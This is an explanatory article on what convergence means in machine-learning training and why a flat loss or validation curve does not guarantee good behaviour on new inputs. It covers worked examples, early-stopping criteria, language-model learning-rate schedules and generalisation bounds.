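# Convergence as a stopping criterion in machine learning, and why a converged metric does not guarantee correct behaviour on new inputs

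## What does it mean for training to converge?

In machine learning, training has converged when further training barely changes a chosen quantity, such as the model's average error on its training data. Engineers commonly treat convergence as a reason to stop training and put the model into use, because more computing time would bring little improvement. Convergence is good evidence that the training procedure can do little better on the data and measure it was given, but much weaker evidence that the model will behave correctly on new inputs.

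A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The number of parameters may range from two in a toy model to billions in a large language model. Training is a search for parameter values that give good outputs, and a computer needs a numerical measure of output quality to run that search. This measure is the loss, a penalty that is large when the output is far from the right answer and small when it is close. The training loss is the average penalty over the training data.

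Most of the search is gradient descent. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The engineer chooses the learning rate, or step size. Computing the gradient over millions of examples for a single step takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses a small random sample, called a batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples are split into batches of 50, so an epoch is 20 steps.

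For models that sort inputs into classes, people usually also report accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. They measure loss and accuracy on three separate data sets. The training set is used to update the model's parameters, the validation set to choose among models or stopping points, and the test set to estimate how well the chosen model performs. The validation and test sets are kept out of training. The test set also has to be separate from the validation set because the model with the best validation score probably owes part of that score to luck.

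Two further terms describe what can go wrong on new inputs. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on fresh data from the same source. Distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs the model receives in use, as when a model trained on daytime street scenes has to work at night. The night scenes are then out-of-distribution inputs. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data can reveal a generalisation gap, but not how well the model performs at night, because it contains no night scenes.

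### Four things called convergence

Google's glossary defines convergence as a state in which loss values change very little, or not at all, with each iteration. It adds that a model converges when additional training won't improve it. The second statement is much stronger than the first because, as the same entry notes, the loss sometimes stays constant for many iterations before descending, which can give "a false sense of convergence".

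Someone who reports that training has converged might mean any of four things: the parameters have stopped moving, the gradient is near zero, the loss is changing by less than a tolerance, or a validation score has levelled off. SciPy's *least_squares*, a widely used curve-fitting routine, has separate tests for the change in the loss, the change in the parameters and the size of the gradient, and it reports success if any one of them passes. scikit-learn's *MLPClassifier*, which trains small neural networks, reports convergence when the loss or score fails to improve by a tolerance, 0.0001 by default, for a set number of iterations in a row.

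In the simplest case, every step uses all the data, the learning rate is fixed and small, and the loss is smooth. The parameters, the gradient and the training loss then settle together. Each step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so they stop exactly when the gradient is zero. The loss falls at each step by roughly the learning rate times the square of the gradient's length, so it can look flat before the gradient reaches zero. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.001, for example, the loss falls by about half a millionth per step, which looks like a horizontal line on a typical plot.

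Outside simple cases, the only safe inference is that if the parameters have stopped changing, so has everything computed from them on fixed data, including the loss, the validation score and the gradient. But the gradient need not be zero. One reason is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proves this for a model with one weight w and the loss (a/2)(w − c)², whose minimum is at w = c. With a constant decay coefficient λ, gradient descent instead settles at ac/(a + λ), where the gradient step and the decay cancel. For a = c = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.91. This is expected, because the procedure minimises the loss plus a penalty on large weights, but it leaves the gradient of the loss itself nonzero.

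A steady loss does not imply steady parameters. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Within each period of constant learning rate, the loss levelled off but the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant. To check whether they had stopped too early, they ran one configuration for 300 epochs. They saw no clear progress after about 50, and the gradient had not shrunk. They found the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image set, the gradient could go to zero, so the effect depends on the task.

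During training, the parameters can keep circulating through a region while the loss, averaged over time, holds steady. For example, on the two-parameter function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 quickly reaches a fixed point. At 0.04, it keeps jumping among a few points, and only the running average of the loss converges. This example uses no random batches, so the effect does not require noise. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes the same behaviour in neural networks, where steps too large for the curvature prevent the parameters from settling at a stationary point (where the gradient is zero), but the loss still falls, unevenly, in the long run.

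A model's parameters can keep changing after its score has stopped improving. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. All of them had reached zero error by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving through flat regions for the remaining 100 epochs. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, over two trillion tokens (word fragments) of training at a constant learning rate. For 16 Python constructs whose grammar forces a particular next token, the loss at those positions reached its floor within the first 4% of training. Yet for all 169 constructs in the study, the set of neurons most responsive to each construct was still changing at the last checkpoint. At the end of training, removing the neurons that had carried a construct early on did no clearly greater damage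 than removing a random set. The study covers one model and measures loss only where grammar leaves little choice, but within those limits, the behaviour settled early while the mechanism behind it was still changing at the end.

Gradient size is also a poor gauge of convergence in large language models because it can grow late in training. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) showed a run in which the gradient's length more than doubled towards the end. He traced the rise to an interaction between weight decay, the normalisation layers that rescale signals inside the network, and a falling learning rate. These push the ratio of gradient length to weight length towards √(2λ/γ), where λ is the decay coefficient and γ the learning rate, so cutting γ by a factor of 100 raises the target ratio tenfold. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented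 language model, also describes a late rise as standard and its own run, where the gradient peaked halfway and then declined, as an exception. Training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 normally ended with near-zero gradients, but Defazio does not expect them on large, noisy data sets used for only one or a few passes, even close to a minimum.

A flat validation score is the loosest of the four. Accuracy measures only whether predictions are right or wrong. If a classifier's probability for the correct digit rises from 0.6 to 0.99, its accuracy is unchanged, while its loss on that image drops from about 0.51 to 0.01. Training can therefore still be improving the model substantially while accuracy stays flat. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that image classifiers with fairly stable accuracy vary widely in their predictions on individual images. A flat training loss doesn't guarantee a flat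 validation score either. In grokking, accuracy on unseen data jumps long after accuracy on the training data has reached its maximum.

### When a zero gradient means the best possible loss

For some models a zero gradient settles the matter, at least as far as the training loss goes. A loss is convex if its surface never dips below any of its tangent planes. Write g for the gradient at the current weights w. Then for any other weights v,

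L(v) ≥ L(w) + g · (v − w)

If the gradient g is zero, the last term vanishes and no weights v have a lower loss than the current weights w, so w is a global minimum. If g is small but not zero, the loss can exceed the minimum by at most the gradient's length times the distance from w to the best weights. A small gradient therefore guarantees a loss near the minimum only when that distance is modest. This reasoning applies to linear regression with squared error because its loss is convex.

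A neural network's loss is generally not convex, so a zero gradient may mark a global minimum, a local minimum with better points elsewhere, or a saddle point, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) includes a case where training ended at a stationary point that was not a global minimum. A small network trained on 8,000 examples stalled at a training loss of about 0.082. To check whether large steps were preventing a perfect fit, the experimenters restarted from that point with a decaying learning rate. The loss fell to just above 0.0815 and stayed there. This was not necessarily a problem, because the noise in the data was about 0.09 and a perfect fit would have meant memorising it.

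### What else flattens a curve

The most obvious cause of a flattening training curve is the learning rate. Most large training runs lower it on a schedule, often close to zero by the end. Each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so the curve flattens partly because the steps shrink, even if the model still has more to learn.

Noise from small batches can flatten a loss curve before the loss reaches its minimum. Each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, so at a fixed learning rate the parameters jitter around a low region instead of settling into it, and the average loss stays above the minimum. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, this gap is roughly proportional to the learning rate. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a schedule that holds the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. During the constant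 phase, the loss improves slowly and remains higher than under other schedules. It then falls sharply when the rate drops, often to a better final value. They conjecture that the loss surface resembles a river valley, in which large steps bounce the parameters between the hillsides while also carrying them downstream. The bouncing keeps the loss high, which hides the downstream progress until the steps shrink.

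Gradient descent slows down near any point of zero gradient, whether it is a minimum or a saddle point (*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, 2024). The loss can also plateau and then fall abruptly. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, with sums wrapping round at 17. The loss barely moved between about steps 50 and 150, then fell suddenly to its optimum. During the plateau, the model already got the first output right, which only requires copying, and tended to repeat one token for the rest. Its attention, which sets how heavily each position draws on earlier ones, was shifting steadily towards the correct pattern. Artificially strengthening attention to the correct positions shortened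 the plateau, and weakening it made the plateau last longer. Every batch was fresh, so the loss on unseen data was as flat as the training loss, and a validation curve would not have shown that training was unfinished.

Finally, a score may stop improving because it has reached its limit. Lipton's digit classifiers could not improve on zero error. A score near its limit can also give almost no information. In Google's example, snow falls on 25 days a century in a subtropical city, so a model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate. The model has no predictive skill, but its accuracy can rise by at most 0.07 percentage points.

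### A worked example with two weights

All of the preceding causes could be absent, and the loss convex, and a flat curve could still mislead. Take a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). The two inputs are uncorrelated, and the average of x₁² is 1 while the average of x₂² is only 0.001: the second input is almost always close to zero in the training data. The loss is half the mean squared error, which works out as

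L = ½ [ (w₁ − 1)² + 0.001 (w₂ − 1)² ]

The gradient's entries are (w₁ − 1) and 0.001 (w₂ − 1). With a learning rate of 0.5, each step therefore multiplies the error in the first weight by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the error in the second by 1 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.9995. Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) describes this general pattern for gradient descent on bowl-shaped losses. The error splits into independent components, each shrinking at its own constant rate, and the components along which the loss curves least take the longest to converge.

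The table below shows training starting from (0, 0). The last column gives the loss on new inputs, which are still uncorrelated and whose mean squares are both 1.

| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5005 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 0.1255 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.0025 | 0.00099 | 0.498 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0050 | 0.00050 | 0.495 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.0100 | 0.00049 | 0.490 |

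After 20 steps, the training loss has fallen about a thousandfold and changes by about 0.0000005 per step. The gradient's length is about 0.001. Because the loss is convex, this small gradient indicates that the training loss is within 0.0005 of its lowest possible value. However, the second weight has moved only one hundredth of the way to its true value. This hardly affects the training loss because x₂ stays near zero in the training data. On the new inputs, x₂ matters as much as x₁, and the loss has only halved.

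A validation set from the original source would not have exposed the problem, because x₂ is tiny there too and the validation loss would also be about 0.00049. A stricter tolerance would have exposed it. From the seventh step on, the loss improves by less than scikit-learn's default tolerance of 0.0001 per step. SciPy's default test on the loss requires the improvement to be less than one part in a hundred million of the loss itself. At step 20 the loss is still falling by a thousandth of its value per step, so training would continue under that test, and the second weight would reach 0.99 after about 9,200 steps.

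Training for longer works only because x₂ varies a little in the training data. If x₂ were always zero, the second entry of the gradient would be zero from the start and w₂ would never leave its initial value. Training would still reach a global minimum with a loss of zero, and the parameters, gradient, loss and validation score would all converge by any tolerance, but the loss on the new inputs would be 0.5.

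## How is it decided when to stop training?

Training commonly stops after a fixed number of steps, when the training loss or gradient meets a set tolerance, or when a validation score stops improving, which is called early stopping. Only early stopping uses data from outside the training set.

With a fixed budget, developers choose the number of steps, epochs or tokens before training begins. This makes the amount of compute predictable, but the stopping point doesn't depend on convergence, so the run may end while the loss is still falling or long after it has levelled off.

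A tolerance does check for convergence, but, as the example with two weights showed, a run can meet it while a weight is still far from its final value. Some other fields have stopping rules that aim at the remaining error itself. In Monte Carlo estimation, a computer averages random samples to approximate an unknown mean μ. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, review rules designed to stop at the first sample size n for which

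P(|μₙ − μ| > ε) ≤ δ

Here μₙ is the average of n samples, ε is the error the user will accept, and δ is the accepted probability that the error exceeds ε. A tolerance on a neural network's training loss provides no such guarantee, even that the loss is close to the lowest the network could reach.

### Early stopping with patience

When a network trains on the same examples many times, its validation error often falls at first and later rises while the training error keeps falling. The simplest form of early stopping ends training at the first rise in validation error and returns the weights from the previous check.

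Real validation curves are jagged, which makes it hard to tell when to stop training. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows a small network's validation curve that has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest point came at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping just after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, and improved the validation error by only 1.1%.

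The usual remedy is patience, which is the number of checks without improvement that the engineer will accept. With one check per epoch, a patience of T and a maximum of E epochs, the algorithm is:

1. Set the best score to the worst possible value and a counter to zero.
2. Train for one epoch and compute the score on the validation set.
3. If the score is strictly better than the best so far, record it, save a checkpoint and reset the counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
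4. If the counter has reached T, or training has reached epoch E, stop and return the saved checkpoint. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose the patience T is 3 and the validation accuracies for the first six epochs are 70%, 74%, 75%, 74%, 75% and 74.5%. The tie at epoch 5 does not count as an improvement, so training stops after epoch 6 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 3. If accuracy would have reached 78% at epoch 7, training would have needed a patience of at least 4 to get there.

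Chance also affects the decision, because the validation set is finite. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 75%, the score on 1,000 random examples has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) notes that a small validation set gives a noisy score, which can cause training to stop at the wrong time, while a large one leaves less data for training.

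### Prechelt's comparison of stopping criteria

In the 1990s, researchers mostly picked their stopping criteria ad hoc. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, measured what the choice costs by comparing 14 criteria from three families. Write E_tr(t) and E_va(t) for the training and validation errors after epoch t, and E_opt(t) for the lowest validation error up to that epoch. The first family uses the generalisation loss, the percentage by which the validation error exceeds its best value so far:

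GL(t) = 100 × [ E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1 ]

The criterion GL_α stops training as soon as GL(t) exceeds a threshold α.

Prechelt reasoned that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse while the training error is still falling quickly. The second family therefore divides the generalisation loss by the training progress over the last k epochs:

P_k(t) = 1000 × [ (mean of E_tr over the last k epochs) / (minimum of E_tr over the last k epochs) − 1 ]

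PQ_α stops when GL(t) / P_k(t) exceeds α. The third family, UP_s, stops when the validation error has risen in each of s successive strips of k epochs, however small the rises. Prechelt set k to 5 throughout.

For example, suppose the lowest validation error so far is 0.200 and the current one is 0.206, so GL is 3. If the last five training errors are 0.105, 0.104, 0.102, 0.101 and 0.100, their mean is 2.4% above their minimum, so P is 24 and GL/P is 0.125. GL₂ would stop training, but PQ₀.₅ would continue. If the mean were only 0.1% above the minimum, P would be 1 and GL/P would be 3, enough to trigger even PQ₂.

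None of these criteria is certain to end a run, so Prechelt also stopped training when P fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs. Each run returned the weights with the lowest validation error seen, regardless of which rule ended it.

The experiment covered 12 problems, each with between 214 and 7,200 examples split into training, validation and test data in three ways. Prechelt used 12 network layouts with each of two types of output unit, making 24 architectures. He applied all 14 criteria to each of the 1,296 runs.

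Slower criteria gave slightly better networks but took much longer. Average test error was about 4% lower with PQ₃, one of the slowest criteria, than with UP₂, the fastest, but training took about four times as long. UP₂ found the lowest validation error reached by any of the criteria in 59% of runs, and PQ₃ did so in 80%. Much of the extra time was wasted, because PQ₃ ran on average for about three times as many epochs as it took to reach the weights it returned. No family of criteria had a large advantage over the others.

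One exception was a problem called *building*, on which all the GL criteria did badly. Prechelt notes that one of the problem's data splits was the only one in the study made chronologically rather than at random. In such a split, the validation examples come from a different period than the training examples, so a rise in validation error may reflect the change of period as well as overfitting.

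These networks were tiny by present standards, and the training algorithm used the whole training set for every update. Modern networks shouldn't be expected to show the same exact trade-off of 4% better generalization for four times the training time.

### Choosing a checkpoint and ending a run

In early stopping, a validation score determines both which checkpoint to keep and when the run ends, which limits the checkpoints available to choose from. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses in *Don't stop me now*. They trained classifiers with three losses: the standard cross-entropy and two alternatives, C-Loss and PolyLoss. They judged the results by three target metrics: accuracy; macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight; and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which accounts for every type of correct and incorrect prediction. They chose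 checkpoints using either one of the three losses or the target metric itself, computed on validation data.

The researchers trained small one-layer networks on 26 tabular data sets, and ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier, on two image sets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. They let every run finish as planned, then worked out where early stopping with a patience of 20 epochs would have ended it. They measured the gap between the test score of the selected checkpoint and the best test score at any epoch of the full run, as a fraction of that best score. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap, which only the worst 5% of cases exceed, for networks trained with cross-entropy on the tabular data.

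| Validation criterion | Macro-F1, full run | Macro-F1, early stopping | MCC, full run | MCC, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| PolyLoss | 0.312 | 0.337 | 0.159 | 0.187 |
| C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 | 0.129 | 0.279 |
| The target metric itself | 0.171 | 0.434 | 0.107 | 0.324 |

When the checkpoint was chosen after the full training run, the target metric was the best criterion and cross-entropy was the worst or tied for worst. When the same criterion was also used to decide when to stop training, the ranking reversed.

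A likely reason is that metrics based on right and wrong answers move in jumps. The smallest tabular sets had 1,000 examples, which left about 135 for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 0.7 percentage points. Such a score can go 20 epochs without a new best while the loss is still falling slowly, and these runs could last 20,000 epochs. The reversal was not universal. For image classifiers trained with cross-entropy and judged by accuracy, choosing by accuracy left a smaller gap than choosing by cross-entropy, both over the full run (0.018 against 0.183) and under early stopping (0.030 against 0.183). The worst result came from image classifiers trained with C-Loss and judged by macro-F1, where stopping early on macro-F1 raised the gap from 0.037 to 0.972 and lost almost all of the attainable score.

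Apicella and colleagues tested only one patience value and no transformers, so their rankings may not hold in other settings. But if the computing budget allows, it is safer to train past the apparent optimum and choose a checkpoint afterwards, though the best validation score will again be partly due to luck.

### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy improves

On the image sets, the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy could be far from the most accurate one. Cross-entropy, unlike accuracy, depends on the model's confidence. The loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that this loss is lowest when p is 1.

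For example, two checkpoints from the same run might each sort the same ten validation images into two classes. The early checkpoint gets seven right, with 70% confidence in every answer, and the late one gets eight right, with 99% confidence in every answer.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Average loss | Average loss after rescaling confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Late | 80% | 0.93 | 0.50 |

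The late checkpoint is more accurate, but its two confident mistakes cost 4.6 each and push the average loss up by half.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test loss and test error both dropped when the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 250. The test loss then rose, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and that confidence is often excessive on new images.

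*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) recommends using the validation error rate to decide when to stop, rather than the validation loss or a plateau in the training loss. The recommendation follows from a proof about linear classifiers, whose decision boundary can keep improving long after the training loss has become very small. But in a small CIFAR-10 experiment, *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss was the better warning sign. It reached its minimum around epochs 4 to 6. From epoch 6 to epoch 9, the training loss fell by more than 60%, while validation accuracy fell from 74.77% to 73.60%.

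*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing calibration error from the validation loss used to decide when to stop. It splits the loss into calibration error, which comes from general over- or underconfidence, and refinement error, which comes from failing to tell the classes apart. The two reach their lowest points at different times, so the epoch with the lowest total loss is best for neither. Calibration error is also easy to correct after training. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number, fitted on held-out data, then renormalises them, which changes the model's confidence but not its choice of class. In the example above, it would lower the late checkpoint's confidence from 99% to 80% and its loss from 0.93 to 0.50, while the early checkpoint is already calibrated.

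They therefore propose rescaling at every epoch and using the loss that remains to decide when to stop. For image classifiers on three data sets, this gave a lower final test loss than stopping based on the ordinary validation loss, even when both models also had temperature scaling at the end. It also helped on most of the tabular data sets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results were noisier on smaller or easier ones.

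### How large language-model runs end

Developers of large language models usually decide before pretraining how many tokens to train on. The learning-rate schedule has to fit the length of the run, and overfitting is less of a concern than in the runs above because developers often use most of the text only once or a few times.

For years the standard learning-rate schedule was a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls from its peak along half a cosine wave. According to a survey of schedules in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), GPT-3's learning rate fell to 10% of its peak over 260 billion tokens and stayed there until training ended at 300 billion. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that a cosine much longer than the run gives a worse model. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) explains why the cosine should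 be as long as the run. If it is too long, the run ends before the learning rate has fallen far enough, and if it is too short, the model spends too little time at high rates, where it makes most of its progress.

Under a cosine schedule, a plateau at the end of training is poor evidence that the model has learned all it can. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) attributes the late improvement in loss to the falling learning rate, and notes that the final rate is generally too low for much further progress. Raising the rate again causes loss spikes, and training recovers from them slowly.

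Many recent runs instead use warmup-stable-decay, the constant-then-falling schedule that Wen and colleagues studied. A common form of the decay, given in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), multiplies the peak rate by

1 − √(fraction of the decay phase completed)

Halfway through the decay, the rate is 29% of its peak. At nine tenths it is 5%, and at the end it is zero.

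The developers of LLM-jp-4, a family of Japanese and English models, used this schedule to finish the same run several times (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They branched off copies of their 8-billion-parameter model and decayed the learning rate to zero in each copy, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Benchmark scores rose quickly in each branch once the decay began, while the main run continued at the full learning rate and kept improving. The branch that ended at 2.1 trillion tokens stopped changing only because its learning rate had reached zero. The final model trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, and its scores again rose sharply when the last decay began.

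Other reports are harder to interpret because several things changed at once. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, the loss dropped just as the learning rate began to fall, the data mix changed and the training passages became longer. The developers say they can't tell from the loss curve how much each change contributed. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small model for European languages, attributes a similar drop to better data, although the learning rate was falling at the same time. Earlier in that run, when gains shrank, the developers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value and kept training.

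A planned end can also move for reasons unrelated to convergence. The training loss of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra began to climb at around 16 trillion tokens, and the developers could not determine why. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that they returned to a checkpoint at 15 trillion, found that starting the learning-rate decay at that point mitigated the problem, and cut the planned total to 20 trillion. The run ended on this revised schedule. The developers then used benchmark scores to choose the final model from a large set of merged checkpoints, made by averaging the weights from different stretches of training, looking for a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

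Validation loss still matters when text is scarce and the model reads it many times. In the study of data-constrained pretraining, after each phase of training at a constant learning rate, the researchers went back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and began decaying the learning rate from there.

### Why reinforcement learning lacks a stable signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that earn reward more likely. There is no fixed data set to converge on, because each update changes how the agent acts and therefore which situations it encounters next. Recordings of an earlier version's behaviour soon stop being a fair validation set.

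The loss doesn't help much either. Many methods weight each action by how much better it turned out than expected, so the average loss can be near zero for both weak and strong agents. Developers can use the reward instead, but it is noisy. If an agent succeeds in half of its attempts, its success rate over 100 test episodes has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a patience rule could easily stop training because of bad luck. Developers can average over more episodes, or fix the amount of training in advance and compare saved checkpoints afterwards.

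Averaging doesn't help when the agent has stopped exploring. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 10, and the agent pulls the second with probability p. Its expected reward is 1 + 9p. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for a single parameter θ, the gradient of the expected reward is 9p(1 − p). Early luck or a bad starting point may have left p at one in a million. The expected reward is then 1.000009 and the gradient about 0.000009, and the agent has only a 0.1% chance of ever trying the better lever in 1,000 pulls. Reward and gradient both look converged, even though the agent is getting only about a tenth of the reward it could.

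## What does a low training loss prove about new inputs of the same kind?

A low training loss alone proves nothing about new inputs, even when all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one source, as this section assumes. It becomes evidence when combined with a limit on how many different models training could have produced, but the guarantees are loose for large networks. A score on examples kept out of training gives a much tighter guarantee, though only about average performance.

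### A model fixed in advance

Suppose someone fixes a classifier first and then draws n examples. The measured error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and the true error is the share it would get wrong over the whole source. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two are far apart:

P(|measured error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The same inequality holds for any loss that stays between 0 and 1. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives the margin:

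ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0136, so we can be 95% confident that the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so the margin is the same for a model with two parameters and a model with a trillion. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

Training error doesn't meet the condition, because it is measured on the same examples used to choose the model. If 1,024 models each answer yes-or-no questions at random, any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all 10 questions in a training set right, well below the 1.3% bound from Hoeffding's inequality. But the chance that at least one of them gets all 10 right is 63%. A training procedure that keeps the best model will therefore usually reach zero training error with a model that is right half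 the time on new questions.

### Counting the possible models

The standard repair is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For M models, all listed before anyone sees the data, the chance that any of them has a measured error more than ε from its true error is at most M times Hoeffding's limit. The margin becomes

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

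With 1,024 models and 10 questions, this is 73 percentage points, so a perfect training score guarantees an accuracy of only 27%.

The union bound is the simplest route to uniform convergence, which means that measured and true error are close for every model in a class, so it doesn't matter which one training picks. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces uniform convergence to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971 and describes it as the most popular tool for proving generalisation. For infinite classes, theorists replace the number of models, M, with a measure of the class's flexibility. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best-matching model in the class fits training examples labelled +1 or −1 by coin flips, averaged over many rounds of flips. A value near 0 means the class can't fit noise, and a value of 1 means it can fit any labels.

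The margin depends on M only through its logarithm, so the union bound can be useful even for long lists, but the lists for neural networks are very long. A small image classifier with 1.65 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has about 26 million bits and therefore 2 to the power of 26 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the margin is 13.5. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, because the error can't exceed 1 anyway. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the whole model would have to fit into about 1,440 bits, or 90 parameters.

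This calculation could be too pessimistic. Gradient descent may reach only a small, simple subset of those settings, which would make the effective M far lower.

### Networks that fitted random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. This left no relation between images and labels to learn. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing the training settings.

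The table compares training on true and random labels, without weight decay or random cropping of the images. On the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
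| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels, and once the networks began to fit the random labels, they converged quickly. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy but only 0.11% test accuracy.

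This result rules out any guarantee based on the training loss alone. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that this network would have a low true error if this procedure trained it on 50,000 examples to nearly zero training loss. The theorem would also apply to the run on random labels, where its conclusion is false. Rademacher complexity does not provide a guarantee either, because its value is close to 1 for a network that fits random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why appealing to a small effective class also fails. If the class were simple, the unavoidable errors on new images would have had to appear as training errors too, and they did not.

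Standard regularization made little difference. With weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. One exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

The same Inception network also fitted the true labels perfectly and classified 86% of new images correctly, so the experiment does not show that a perfect fit is harmful. It shows that a guarantee of accuracy on new images must also rest on something that differs between the two runs. One option is to include some randomly labelled examples in the training set. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a 2021 result by Garg and colleagues that a model has provably generalised if it fits the clean examples but not the random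 ones. This check has to happen before the model fits the random labels as well.

### Why a smaller class may not help

Another response was to apply uniform convergence only to the models that training produces on real data. Nagarajan and Kolter found two problems with this approach in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019).

Many newer generalization bounds replaced the parameter count with measures of how large the weights are or how far they have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their fitted rates imply that ten times as much data cut the test error by about 63% but raised the bounds nearly fivefold, because the weights moved further with more data to fit. These runs updated the weights after every example, and the problem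 was less severe with larger batches.

The second problem was a proof, and a linear classifier is enough to see how it works. Each input has a few signal coordinates that determine its class, and a very large number of pure-noise coordinates, many more than there are training examples. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each example. Its weights end up containing the correct signal direction plus a copy of the noise in every training example. Counting a positive score as a correct answer, the average scores are:

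| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed in sign | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is right on nearly all new inputs because their noise is unrelated to the noise it stored. But it misclassifies every example in a copy of its training set where the sign of the noise is flipped. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, that copy was as likely to be drawn from the source as the original.

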